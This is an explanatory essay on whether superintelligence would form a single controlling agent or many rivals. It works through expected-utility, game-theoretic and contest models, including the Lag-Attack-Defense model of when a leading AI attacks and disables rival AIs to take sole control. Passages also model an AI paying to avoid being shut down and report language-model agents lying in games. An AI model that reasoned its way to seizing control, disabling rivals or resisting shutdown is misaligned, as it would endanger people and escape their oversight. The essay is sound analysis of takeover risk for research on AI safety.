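# One superintelligence or many: how rival AIs change what each can expect, believe and bargain for

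## The singleton assumption and the question it leaves out

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) defines a superintelligence as an AI that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. The definition covers only ability, not the system's goals or how many such systems there would be. Theorists often assume that one AI becomes superintelligent and no rival can affect its plans, then ask what it will do with the world. This premise is called the singleton assumption. There is a good deal of argument for it, but it leaves out what an AI should expect, believe and do if others of comparable power exist.

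Theorists usually describe a superintelligence as an agent with a utility function, which assigns each outcome a number. Saying that an AI "wants" an outcome means only that its function gives that outcome a high number, whatever goes on inside the machine. An agent seldom knows exactly what an action will lead to, so it multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the products to get the action's expected utility. The theory has the agent pick the action with the highest expected utility. In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy four consistency conditions behaves as though it were maximising expected utility for some such function, so the model also covers many agents that never do the calculation explicitly.

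An AI whose only goal is to compute digits of pi might have to choose between building a large new computing site and carrying on with its present machines. Building has a 70 per cent chance of working (utility 100) and a 30 per cent chance of failing and wasting most of the AI's resources (utility 20). Carrying on guarantees a utility of 70. The expected utility of building is 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 20 = 76, which is more than 70, so the AI builds.

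### What a singleton is

Bostrom (2005) used the word "singleton" before the book, in *What is a Singleton?*, a short note published in a journal the following year. He borrowed the word from set theory, where it means a set with one member, and used it for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and has effective control over the major features of its domain, such as taxes and the division of territory.

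A singleton does not have to be an AI. It could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship, and Bostrom also counts a moral code that enforces itself. Such a code might require its followers to favour one another. Once enough agents have adopted it and can check on one another, those still outside have a selfish reason to join, and the code may spread to everyone. If it is detailed enough to coordinate behaviour across the whole of society, it is a singleton with nobody in charge. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton while remaining almost invisible in daily life, enforcing a few background conditions and leaving the world's inhabitants to their own disagreements.

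An agent counts as a singleton when no one within reach can interfere with it. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies existed nearby. But two singletons could coexist in the universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

Bostrom favours a good singleton because it could solve global coordination problems, in which independent parties, each acting sensibly, together produce a result they all wanted to avoid. His first example is arms races, which are costly even when no war follows. He also fears a race to colonise space that uses up the resources the racers want, and evolutionary competition that selects for ways of life nobody would have chosen. An agency with no rivals could stop all of these. But he also objects that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilisation goes bad with it. When a single state ruins its economy today,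 competitors overtake it, people leave, and reformers can draw on the ideas and example of better-run neighbours. None of this could happen under a bad singleton, because there would be no other states.

He thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton, partly because human societies have grown from bands to chiefdoms to nation states and international bodies. This trend is weak evidence, since it fits equally well with a world where a few very large powers never merge. Because he claimed only that a singleton will form "eventually", his hypothesis allows for centuries of rivalry first, and for a singleton that people or AIs create by treaty. The singleton assumption in writing on AI risk is the much stronger claim that the first superintelligence, or something very near it, takes sole control by itself.

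### Why early writers expected one AI

The usual argument for that stronger claim starts from a passage by the mathematician I. J. Good. *Paths to singleton*, an essay on how one agent might come to control everything, takes this passage as the standard statement of the argument. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed every human at all intellectual activities would design better machines than humans can. Those machines would then design even better ones. Good called the result an intelligence explosion.

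Whether there will be one superintelligence or many depends partly on how fast AI improves. If AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it in days, even a small head start is enough for one project to win. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist who argued the case against the economist Robin Hanson in a series of blog posts in 2008, imagined a state that is one day ahead in running human researchers as software. With advanced manufacturing already in place, the software researchers might speed themselves up to a hundred thousand times human pace within an hour and a million times within another. In this scenario, a competitor one day behind has then lost. The leader holds what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to take complete control of the world. The size of the lead needed depends on the opposition. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Decisive strategic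 advantage* notes that a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

An AI that could take control might not choose to. Strong agents in human society mostly trade with weaker ones, and *Paths to singleton* gives two reasons: conquest uses up a lot of resources, and it destroys the weaker party's skill, which is often the most valuable thing that party has. Neither reason necessarily applies among AIs. A sufficiently superior AI might win using few resources, and it could replace the lost skill by running copies of itself on the captured hardware. It would also have a motive to keep new competitors from arising, since each could threaten its goals. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, Bostrom adds that much of what restrains people would not restrain a machine. People are reluctant to stake everything they own on an even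 chance of doubling it, but an AI whose utility rises in proportion to what it controls would not be averse to that bet.

The favourite historical example is the United States when it alone had nuclear weapons, and even that example is disputed. One commenter on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on Bostrom's book, argued that an unscrupulous American government could have used its first few bombs to dominate the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and most of its manufacturing in 1941 and 1942, and that losing a few cities would not have crippled it. In the same discussion, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted that a very fast change in capability would probably give its owner a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised the world. Without such a fast change, he saw little reason to treat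 AI as exceptional.

The argument therefore depends heavily on speed, which Hanson (2008) found the hardest part to believe in his response, *Total Tech Wars*. An AI that doubled its abilities in an hour would be improving far faster than earlier trends would predict. More importantly, its whole rise would have to take less time than the usual lead of one research team over the next, and less time than others need to react. If it takes longer, the followers will still be competing when the leader gets there.

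They would then arrive at a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several AIs hold enough power to affect one another's plans. Bostrom devotes one chapter of *Superintelligence* to this possibility. *Superintelligence 17*, another post from the reading group, warns against taking this limited coverage as a sign that experts agreed on a singleton; Hanson, for example, thought several powers were more likely. The first part of the chapter is mainly about what happens to people. Where machines can cheaply replace human workers and the law protects property, wages fall to about the cost of running the machine, the owners of capital receive nearly all income, and population may grow until resources run short. These economic questions are important, but they are separate from the question of what any one AI should do about the others.

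According to *The Future of AI is Many, Not One* (2026), most developers still aim at one maximally powerful model, and most research on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue goals compatible with human ones, still focuses on a single superintelligent system. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) sketches an alternative in which human-level general intelligence emerges from an economy of specialised agents, none of which has it alone, because a specialist will often do a given job slightly more cheaply than a generalist. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that even a system designed without regard to other agents will meet people, institutions and other algorithms as soon as it is used. The paper also presents the opposing case, that many interacting agents have more points of failure and are harder to oversee than one well-aligned system. That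 may be true, but it is a reason to prefer a world with one AI rather than evidence that we will get one.

### Wants, expectations and choices

What an AI wants, what it can expect to get and what it should do are different things, and saying that rivals "change everything" for it can conflate them. The pi-computing AI shows how they differ.

Suppose a rival appears that might sabotage the new computing site, and the chance of success drops from 70 per cent to 50. The AI wants the same things as before, so its utilities are still 100 for a working site, 20 for a failed one and 70 for staying put. But the expected utility of building is now 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60, which is less than 70, so the AI should stay put. If the rival is weaker and the chance of success drops only to 65 per cent, the expected utility of building is 72. The AI should then build, as it would have done alone, although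 its prospects are worse than they were without the rival.

The orthogonality thesis in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) explains the first of those observations. It states that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something the agent pursues for its own sake. The agent pursues other things, such as computers, energy and security, only as means. Meeting a competitor generally gives an AI no reason to care less about pi. The main exceptions are cases where an AI would gain by rewriting its own goals so that others will trust it.

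Rivals can change which means serve an AI's final goals. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent singleton, which he describes as facing no significant rivals, would have reason to perfect its technology and gather resources without limit under a very wide range of final goals. An AI that has rivals and starts late may find that they already hold the resources within reach, so it would gain nothing from an expansion that would otherwise have been very useful. But an unwanted arms race gives an AI additional reasons to develop technology, beyond those a singleton has.

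### When the other side is choosing too

In the sabotage example, the rival only lowered the probability of success, as bad weather might have. Decision theorists call this a decision against nature, because the agent is uncertain about the world but doesn't face anyone who takes its choice into account. Yudkowsky's best-known statement of the singleton case has this form. He imagined an unfriendly AI with a decisive first-mover advantage that can either share its technology and trade, for 10 units of utility, or take over the universe, for 1,000. On those figures, taking over is obviously better. But the comparison leaves out how anyone else might respond, and Hanson objected to that omission. He remarked that a man who lets it be seen that he means to step on an ant is in trouble if he has badly underestimated what the ant can do.

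Once the others can respond, the problem is a game, in which each party's result depends on what the others choose and everyone chooses knowing this. Suppose two AIs of similar strength can each either trade or try to seize the other's resources. In the invented figures below, the first number in each cell goes to AI A and the second to AI B.

| | B trades | B seizes |
|---|---|---|
| **A trades** | 10, 10 | 0, 8 |
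| **A seizes** | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

Seizing from a peaceful partner brings 8, less than the 10 from continued trade, because the attack destroys part of what the partner would have supplied. Let q be A's estimate of the probability that B will trade. Trading is then worth 10q to A, and seizing is worth 8q + 2(1 − q), or 6q + 2, so trading is better if q is above one half. Unlike the probabilities in the earlier sums, q is A's estimate of an agent that is making the same calculation about A. B's choice depends on how likely B thinks A is to trade, which depends on A's estimate of B, and so on. More data about the AIs' environment will not settle what each should expect. Both trading is stable, because neither AI gains by switching alone. Both seizing is also stable, although it leaves each of them with 2 instead of 10. An observer who knew both utility functions perfectly could not tell from them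 which outcome would occur.

Hanson had described something very like the bad result. He wrote that a total war exists exactly when any substantial group believes it does, and he worried that talk of winner-take-all technology could start one. Yudkowsky answered that this depends on the technology. If progress is smooth, nobody can pull far ahead, whatever people believe. If it is moderately steep, sharing keeps the contestants level and hoarding lets one of them escape, and only in this case can the belief be self-fulfilling. He expected AI progress to be steeper still, so that somebody would end up able to take over however cooperative everyone had been. Changing one payoff moves the table closer to his view. If the reward for seizing from a peaceful partner rises from 8 to 12, seizing becomes the better choice for each AI whatever the other does, though both would still be better off trading.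 This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and *Paths to singleton* suggests that AIs could fall into it if the first to retool for conflict gained a large enough edge.

The same essay usefully distinguishes two levels of foresight. An agent with "nonsocial foresight" plans ahead but assumes that others will keep following their short-run incentives. An agent with "social foresight" expects others to plan too, and to respond to its plans. Under the singleton assumption this distinction is irrelevant, because there is no other agent whose foresight could matter.

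*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) works out when a single AI would gain by confronting a single human authority, then observes that with several AIs the problem becomes a security dilemma with many parties. Most of the parties may prefer peace, but one that does not can still draw the rest into a conflict. Bostrom noted in 2012 that a superintelligence faces strategic considerations even if it is only uncertain whether others exist, and that these complicate its reasons for action in ways nobody yet fully understood.

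## How other AIs enter one AI's expected utility

When other AIs can affect what happens, the probabilities in an AI's expected-utility sum depend on their choices as well as its own. Let a be the AI's action, b one combination of actions by the others, and o an outcome. The expected utility of a is then the sum, over every b and o, of

P(b | a) × P(o | a, b) × U(o).

The first factor is the probability that the others do b, given that the AI does a. The second is the probability of the outcome, given what everyone does. The third is the AI's utility function, which is the same whether or not other AIs exist. An AI that doesn't know whether it has rivals can use the same formula by treating "there is nobody else" as one of the possible values of b. If a project is worth 100 without a rival and 40 with one, and the AI thinks there is a 10 per cent chance of a rival, the project is worth 0.9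 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94.

Decision theorists disagree about the first factor. Some think it should reflect only what the AI's action causes, while others think it should also reflect what the action reveals about other agents that think like it. The difference is usually small for AIs that can observe and affect one another, but it matters a great deal for AIs that cannot.

### What a rival takes away and what it adds

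The most obvious effect is competition for resources. A second AI that wants the same land, electricity or computing hardware makes the first less likely to get it. If they fight, both lose whatever they spend on fighting, and they may damage what they wanted. The economics survey *The theory of contests* gives a contestant's general payoff as its probability of winning times the value of the prize, minus the cost of its effort. This formula can account for damage to the prize because the prize's value can depend on everyone's efforts.

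A rival may also disable the AI, which then loses all the utility it would have produced later. Suppose an AI produces 10 units of utility in each year that it runs, and at the end of each year there is a 5 per cent chance that a rival shuts it down for good. Its expected total is 10 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + …) = 200. Cutting the risk to 2 per cent a year would raise the total to 500, so the AI should be willing to give up as much as 300 units to do so.

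Other AIs can also raise an AI's expected utility. If one AI has processors but no electricity, and another has electricity but no processors, neither can compute anything until they trade. In *Economics of Conflict*, Garfinkel and Skaperdas list such complementarities among the reasons to prefer a settlement to a fight, along with risk aversion and the destruction caused by open conflict. How the parties would divide the gain is a separate question about bargaining.

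Rivals are also a source of information. The pi-computing AI described earlier had a 70 per cent chance of building a working site. Its expected utility was 76 if it built and 70 if it stayed put. Suppose another AI has already tried the same design, and its result shows for certain whether the design works. The first AI can now build if the design worked and stay put if it didn't, which raises its expected utility to 0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × 70 = 91. This assumes that it can see the result or trust the other AI's report. *AI Agent Behavioral Science* (2025), a survey of experiments on agents built from language models, describes games of *Werewolf* in which agents lied about their identities and made up stories to get rivals eliminated. If the pi-computing AI can't tell true reports from false ones, a report is useless to it, and the AI's expected utility goes back to 76.

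The same survey found that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were more forgiving than human players in game-theory experiments, while GPT-4 was more inclined to retaliate. Those models are long out of date, but the contrast is still relevant because an AI would need to estimate how its particular rival behaves, and a general theory of rivals might not help much.

So far, the other AIs have mattered only because they change the probabilities of things the AI already wanted. An AI might also care about other minds for their own sake. If its utility function counts the welfare of any thinking being, another AI's success is part of what it wants. If it values a unit in another's hands at half a unit in its own, losing 100 units to a rival lowers its utility by only 50. Its utility function hasn't changed in this case either, because it gave weight to other minds before any existed. The weight could also be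 negative, in which case the AI would give up some of its own resources to make others fail.

### Fighting over one resource

Suppose an AI wants a resource worth V to it. If it is alone, it takes the resource and gets V. If there are other AIs, they may fight over it, and economists usually model such a fight as a contest of the kind Gordon Tullock introduced. Hirshleifer, in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, treats military combat, election campaigns and lawsuits as the same kind of contest. He notes that "success" can mean either a contestant's chance of winning the whole prize or the share of it that the contestant gets.

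In the standard Tullock contest, each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of the total spending. If one AI spends x and the others together spend Y, its expected net gain is

V × x/(x + Y) − x.

Spending a little more improves the AI's chances but also costs more. The AI does best where these effects balance, which is where the slope of the expression is zero:

V × Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

If there are n equal AIs and they all spend the same amount, then Y = (n − 1)x and x + Y = nx. Substituting these gives x = V(n − 1)/n². Each AI wins with probability 1/n, so it nets

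V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n².

This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no AI can do better by changing its spending while the others keep theirs the same. If the AIs share the resource equally and peacefully, each gets V/n. The table sets V at 900 so that the results are whole numbers.

| Number of AIs | Each spends on fighting | All spend together | Each nets from fighting | Each gets from sharing |
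|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | V = 900 | V = 900 |
| 2 | 225 | 450 | V/4 = 225 | V/2 = 450 |
| 3 | 200 | 600 | V/9 = 100 | V/3 = 300 |
| 10 | 81 | 810 | V/100 = 9 | V/10 = 90 |

With ten AIs, fighting uses up 90 per cent of the resource's value, V. Sharing equally among n AIs would give each one V/n, which is n times what it gets from fighting. But an AI can't count on getting V/n just because everyone would be better off that way. If no other AI spends anything on fighting, one AI can take the whole resource by spending very little, so in this model peaceful sharing collapses unless something prevents such a seizure.

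The figure V/n² also depends on how strongly spending affects the odds. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) generalizes it with a parameter τ (tau), the exponent on each contestant's spending in the formula for the odds. Each contestant nets V × (1/n − τ(n − 1)/n²) if τ is below n/(n − 1), and nothing above that. Setting τ to 1 gives V/n². If τ is 0, spending has no effect on the odds, so nobody spends and each AI expects V/n, the same as from sharing. If τ is 2 or more, the fight consumes the entire value of the prize even with two contestants.

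In the standard contest model, every unit of effort costs the same, so fighting wastes the same fraction of a large prize as of a small one. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a model in which the cost of effort rises with the square of effort, and there effort costs equal a larger fraction of a larger prize. If conflict between AIs were like that, they might waste a larger fraction of a galaxy than of a data centre.

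Hirshleifer compared the standard model, in which success depends on the ratio of the sides' spending, with one in which it depends on the difference. In the difference model, the chance of winning follows an S-shaped logistic curve, and an AI that spends nothing still has some chance against one that spends a little. Two AIs might then stay at peace without any agreement. Suppose V is 900, the first unit of spending would raise an AI's chance of winning by a tenth of a percentage point, and later units would add less. The first unit is then worth 0.9, less than the 1 spent, so neither AI has a reason to start spending.

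### When the others adapt

The contest above happens once. Over a longer period, other AIs can observe what an AI does and adapt to it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, by Rakshit Trivedi and colleagues, describes the difference as a move from a Markov decision process to a Markov game.

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent making a series of decisions. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions open to the agent, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, a reward at each step, and a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action in each state. The probabilities and rewards do not depend on the policy, so there is a best policy, and an agent can in principle learn it from a good enough record of the past.

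A Markov game has several agents, each with its own actions and rewards. The next state depends on what all of them do, so each agent's expected return depends on everyone's policies. Usually no policy is best regardless of what the others do, so theorists look for an equilibrium among the agents' policies. Every finite Markov game has at least one equilibrium, and it may have both good and bad ones, as the earlier game of trading or seizing did.

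Trivedi and colleagues argue that an AI that treats a Markov game as a Markov decision process will tend to undermine itself. Suppose an AI buys electricity from a supplier that another AI runs. At the price in its records, it gains 10 units of utility from each block it buys, so it expects to do best by buying as many blocks as it can. But the supplier notices the new demand. For each block that the AI regularly buys, the supplier raises the price enough to cut the gain on every block by 2. Buying m blocks is then worth m × (10 − 2m). The AI does best by buying 2.5 blocks, which gets it 12.5 instead of the 25 it would expect from its records. Buying more lowers the total, so with 4 blocks it gets only 8 instead of the expected 40.

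The paper uses the chain rule from calculus to split the effect of exploiting a pattern harder into two parts. The direct effect is what the AI would gain if nobody else changed, and the indirect effect comes through the others' responses. If the indirect effect is negative and large enough, it outweighs the direct one. The proposition assumes that the pattern depends on the others behaving as before, that they respond optimally, and that their responses hurt the AI and change smoothly with its policy.

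This position paper only sketches the proof. The result applies if the responses are harmful and large, but it doesn't establish whether the responses to a real superintelligence would be. Some of the paper's own evidence doesn't fit the assumption of harm. It cites experiments in which pricing agents built on language models settled on prices above the competitive level. Each seller's adaptation helped the other sellers, while buyers paid more. Further evidence may come from electricity markets, where language-model agents are beginning to manage generators, batteries and large buildings, according to *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026).

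A capable AI might predict how others will adapt. In the electricity example, an AI that knew the supplier's rule would stop at 2.5 blocks. Trivedi and colleagues reply that a powerful new AI creates situations that no past record covers, that others may respond to the prediction itself, and that the possible combinations of behaviour quickly become too many to compute. These are good reasons to expect prediction errors, but they don't show that the errors would be large enough to make exploitation a losing strategy. They also argue that open societies would not accept an AI that steered them by prediction, however accurate it was. That refusal affects the AI's expected utility only if somebody can enforce it.

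### Rivals that make no difference

The contest model can show how weak a rival must be before it hardly matters. *Guiding Worker Self-Selection in Crowdsourcing Contests* (2026) sets out a general version in which contestants can differ in how well they turn effort into success. Suppose two AIs compete for the resource worth 900, and each unit that A spends counts for r times as much as a unit that B spends. Solving the contest as before, A nets V × r²/(1 + r)² and B nets V/(1 + r)². If they are equally effective, each nets 225. If A is 9 times as effective, it nets 729 and B nets 9. If A is 99 times as effective, it nets 882, nearly what it would have had alone, and B nets less than a tenth of a unit. At least two contestants always take part in this model, so B's effect on A never quite reaches zero.

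However, B may be much better at destroying the resource than at winning it. If B had a 5 per cent chance of destroying it, A would lose another 44 units in expectation, more than twice the 18 it loses through the contest.

If an AI cares only about what happens in its own region, another AI that is permanently out of reach changes none of the outcomes that the first AI's utility function ranks. If the first AI also cares about distant events, the other may raise or lower its expected utility. This affects the first AI's choice only if what happens far away somehow depends on what it does, because an amount that is the same for every action cancels out when the actions are compared.

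*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom, 2024) suggests how this could happen without physical contact. Bostrom uses "cosmic host" to mean the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might be superintelligences, civilisations spread across galaxies, whoever runs our world if it is a simulation, or a god. He thinks one probably exists, partly because the universe may be infinite and partly because we may be living in a simulation.

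A host that could not reach our region might still influence an AI here if the AI cares about places the host controls. The host can predict how the AI will behave and act differently in those places depending on the prediction. An AI that realises this has a reason to behave as the host would like. For example, an AI that values digits of pi wherever they are computed might refrain from seizing everything nearby, in the hope that a distant host will compute digits in return.

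This would not work on an AI that valued only the digits computed on its own hardware. Bostrom also considers hosts that the AI may meet later and hosts that run the simulation it lives in. Those hosts could affect even an AI with purely local goals, but they are not permanently out of reach. He also gives moral reasons for following the host's norms, though he accepts that these may have no effect on a superintelligence without moral motives.

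An AI would also have to know what the host wants. Suppose conforming lowers the AI's utility by 5 units, and some host will reward it with 100 units with probability p. Conforming is then worth it if p is more than 5 per cent. But if there is also a probability q that a different host would give 100 units for doing the opposite, conforming is worth it only if p exceeds q by more than 5 percentage points, and it is hard to see what evidence could establish that. Bostrom, whose paper is an unfinished draft, accepts that members of the host may have conflicting aims and that humans know little about what it would ask of them. He expects a superintelligence to be better at working this out. *What can we say about the cosmic host*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the idea relies on poorly grounded assumptions about what superintelligences will want, whether aliens are rational and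 inclined to expand, and whether advanced minds come to think alike.

### Choices as evidence

Oesterheld (2017), in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*, proposes that if two agents reason in similar ways, what one chooses is evidence about what the other will choose, even if neither can predict the other in detail. He illustrates this with a simplified version of an experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who cannot communicate each choose either to cooperate, which gives every other player 2 dollars, or to defect, which gives the defector 5 dollars. If everyone cooperates, each gets 38 dollars, and if everyone defects, each gets 5. Yet each player gains 5 dollars by defecting, whatever the others do. Hofstadter argued that players who knew they all reasoned alike should cooperate, because they would all reach the same answer. When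 he tried a game of this kind on his friends and colleagues, 14 defected and 6 cooperated.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much similarity the argument needs. Two AIs with no contact each get 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let s be the probability that the other AI makes the same choice as the first, whichever choice that is. On evidential reasoning, the expected utilities are

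cooperate: 3s + 0 × (1 − s) = 3s

defect: 1 × s + 5 × (1 − s) = 5 − 4s.

Cooperating is better if 3s is greater than 5 − 4s, which is true when s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. If s is 90 per cent, cooperating is worth 2.7 and defecting 1.4. If s is 60 per cent, cooperating is worth 1.8 and defecting 2.6.

Even if the other AI is likely to cooperate, the first AI may do better by defecting. Suppose the other AI has a 90 per cent chance of cooperating if the first AI cooperates, and a 50 per cent chance if the first AI defects. Cooperating is then worth 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, so the first AI should defect even on evidential reasoning.

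Causal decision theorists reject the calculation with s. They hold that an agent should consider only what its action causes, and the first AI's action can't affect the choice of an AI it has no contact with. Let q be the probability that the other AI cooperates, which on this view is the same whatever the first AI does. Cooperating is worth 3q and defecting is worth 5q + (1 − q) = 4q + 1. Defecting is better by q + 1, so it is better whatever q is, even if the other AI is an exact copy.

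Oesterheld finds this hard to accept for exact copies. Two identical deterministic programs in identical situations cannot choose differently, so the outcomes worth 5 and 0 are impossible and the real choice is between 3 and 1. A causal theorist would answer that if the copy was going to cooperate anyway, the first AI would have got 5 by defecting. Oesterheld acknowledges that no experiment can settle this, because the two sides disagree only about what would have happened if the AI had chosen differently. He cites a survey of philosophers on Newcomb's problem, a closely related puzzle, in which about 30 per cent gave the causal answer and about 20 per cent the other one.

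The two theories agree more often than this suggests. An AI that follows causal decision theory and expects someone to copy it tomorrow has a reason to commit to cooperating today, because the commitment will cause its copies to cooperate. This reasoning doesn't extend to AIs that already exist elsewhere. The theories also agree when an AI has good independent information about what the other will do, since its own choice then adds little evidence. Oesterheld cites experiments in which 97 per cent of people defected after learning that the other player had defected, and 84 per cent after learning that the other player had cooperated, but only 63 per cent when they didn't know the other player's choice. Evidential reasoning would predict this pattern, though the usual explanation is that people are being irrational.

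AIs on the same planet would probably know a lot about one another and could reward and punish each other directly. Oesterheld thinks that correlated choices rarely matter on Earth for similar reasons. He expects them to matter across a very large universe, where weak correlations with many agents can add up. If an AI's cooperation is evidence that each of a billion distant agents is 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate, it is evidence of 10 million more cooperators. This applies only to agents that take this kind of argument seriously, because a choice made for evidential reasons is no evidence of what agents who ignore such reasons will do. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), which hosts the paper, has gathered later work on the idea, but it is not a current research priority for CLR, according to its *Overview*.

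The AI must also care about what those agents do. If its utility function covers only its own region, 10 million more cooperators elsewhere add nothing to its utility, so it can ignore them whichever decision theory is right.

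## How many rivals make sole control unlikely

A nearby rival, unlike a distant one, can stop an AI from taking sole control if the rival has a defence ready before the AI attacks. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein model this as a race against time in *The Polarity Problem*, a draft they wrote for a fellowship at the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation. They ask how likely a singleton is once at least one strategic, power-seeking AI exists. The draft has apparently never appeared in a journal. The Center's page *Simon Goldstein* lists a journal for another of his papers but not for this one, and his publication list on PhilPeople, a directory of philosophers, did not include it in June 2026.

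### The Lag-Attack-Defense model

In the model, an attack permanently disables any rival that hasn't finished a defence, and fails against any rival that has. The result therefore depends on when each AI is ready. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein use four lengths of time:

- Takeoff time runs from when an AI comes into existence until it is free to pursue its own goals and able to plan an attack or a defence.
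- Lag time is how long after the leader's takeoff begins the laggard's takeoff begins.
- Attack time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out an attack.
- Defence time is how long an AI needs after takeoff to plan and carry out a defence.

The leader can strike once its takeoff time and attack time have passed. Counting from the same moment, the laggard is safe once the lag time, its own takeoff time and its defence time have passed. The model gives both AIs the same takeoff time, so it cancels out, and the leader wins if

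attack time < lag time + defence time.

Suppose an attack takes 10 days and a defence takes 5. If the laggard is 4 days behind, its defence is ready 9 days after the leader finishes takeoff, a day before the attack. If it is 6 days behind, its defence is ready after 11 days, a day too late, even though it can defend twice as fast as the leader can attack.

Anything that slows both AIs by the same proportion helps the laggard. In an example from the draft, attack time is 100, defence time is 50 and the laggard is 51 behind, so the leader's attack is ready at 100 and the laggard's defence at 101. If scarce resources make both attack and defence take 50% longer, the attack is ready at 150 and the defence at 75 + 51 = 126, early enough to stop the leader.

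Nobody knows these times, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein assign probabilities to them. Their simpler method considers only which of the three times is longest, which is next and which is shortest. If either the lag or the defence takes longer than the attack, the leader is certain to win. If the attack takes longest, the leader might still win, because the lag and the defence together might take longer than the attack. For an AI that expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack, Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest these probabilities:

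| Longest, middle, shortest | Assumed probability | Does the leader win? |
|---|---|---|
| Lag, attack, defence | 0.70 | Yes |
| Lag, defence, attack | 0.20 | Yes |
| Defence, attack, lag | 0.01 | Yes |
| Defence, lag, attack | 0.01 | Yes |
| Attack, lag, defence | 0.04 | Perhaps |
| Attack, defence, lag | 0.04 | Perhaps |

The four certain wins add up to 0.92. This is a lower bound, since some of the remaining 0.08 may be wins too. The figure is only an illustration because it rests on the two philosophers' assumptions about the times. They had no measurements of how long one superintelligence would need to disable another.

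The other method models each time with a normal distribution, or bell curve, whose average and standard deviation (a measure of spread) are also assumed. In both examples, the defence averages 3. When the lag averages 60 and the attack 6, the leader's chance of winning is about 1. When the lag averages 15 and the attack 30, the chance is about 0.003.

The second example shows how much the answer depends on these numbers. The lag and the defence together average 18, which is 12 less than the attack. The standard deviations are 3 for the lag, 3 for the attack and 1 for the defence. If the times vary independently, the standard deviation of the difference is √(9 + 9 + 1), or about 4.4. The leader therefore wins only if the difference is nearly three standard deviations from its average, which has a chance of 0.003. Raising the average lag from 15 to 27 increases that chance to one half, and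 raising it to 39 increases it to 0.997. Keeping the average at 15 but doubling the lag's standard deviation to 6 increases the chance to about 0.04.

### What the times might be

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively expect both the lag and the defence to take longer than the attack. Their argument about defence comes from computer security. Suppose a system has 100 flaws, and the attacker and the defender each find one at random. The defender fixes the flaw it found, but there is a 99 per cent chance that the attacker found a different one. If the defender has enough resources to find and fix all 100, the attacker has nothing to exploit. Attackers therefore tend to have the advantage when both sides invest little, and defenders may gain it when both invest a lot. A superintelligence might invest heavily in its own security, so evidence from today's poorly defended systems may not be a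 good guide.

An AI's engineers can fix its flaws before takeoff, which shortens its defence time. If they fix them all by then, the leader wins only if its attack takes less time than the lag.

The lag between developers is likely to be shorter if many projects are competing, because their levels of capability will be closer together. It could be long if progress comes in unpredictable jumps. The lag can be measured, but whether a given lead is decisive depends on how long an attack takes. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of only months could be decisive if there is a rapid intelligence explosion. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that very advanced AI might give its owner a decisive strategic advantage over rivals with today's AI, but not over rivals that are only slightly behind. It describes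 one view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of important weapons, such as drones.

These positions disagree partly about how long an attack would take. A three-month lead would be enormous if an AI could win by breaking into its rivals' computers, which might take days, but it would hardly matter if the AI first had to build factories and millions of drones, which might take years. *Against racing to AGI* adds that well-resourced competitors might steal the leader's model, and a competitor that can run and improve a stolen copy can close most of the gap at once.

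### When an attack is worth the risk

In the simplest version of the model, the leader always attacks. A leader that maximises expected utility attacks only if the chance of winning is high enough. Let p be that chance. Attacking is worth p × u(victory) + (1 − p) × u(failure), and it beats leaving the rival alone if

p > [u(no attack) − u(failure)] / [u(victory) − u(failure)].

The top of the fraction is what the AI loses if it attacks and fails, compared with not attacking. The bottom is the difference in value between winning and failing. Suppose winning is worth 100 to the AI, not attacking 60 and failing 20. The threshold is 40/80, so the AI should attack if its chance of winning is above 50 per cent. If it loses nothing by failing, the threshold is zero and it should attack if it has any chance of winning.

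Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein expect victory to be worth far more than leaving the rival alone, and leaving it alone to be worth somewhat more than a failed attack. If the values are 100, 20 and 10, an AI should attack when its chance of winning is above about 11 per cent. They conclude that a leader will almost always attack unless failure carries a substantial penalty. This follows from the relative values they assume, but those may not hold for some AIs. If peace is worth 95, victory 100 and failure 20, the threshold rises to about 94 per cent, and even an AI with a 92 per cent chance of winning should leave its rival alone. Peace could be worth that much to an AI whose goals need few resources, or to one that cares mostly about the near future. The draft suggests building AIs with such goals. It also suggests making failure worse for the attacker, for example by giving AIs different specialities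 so that a failed attacker loses valuable trade.

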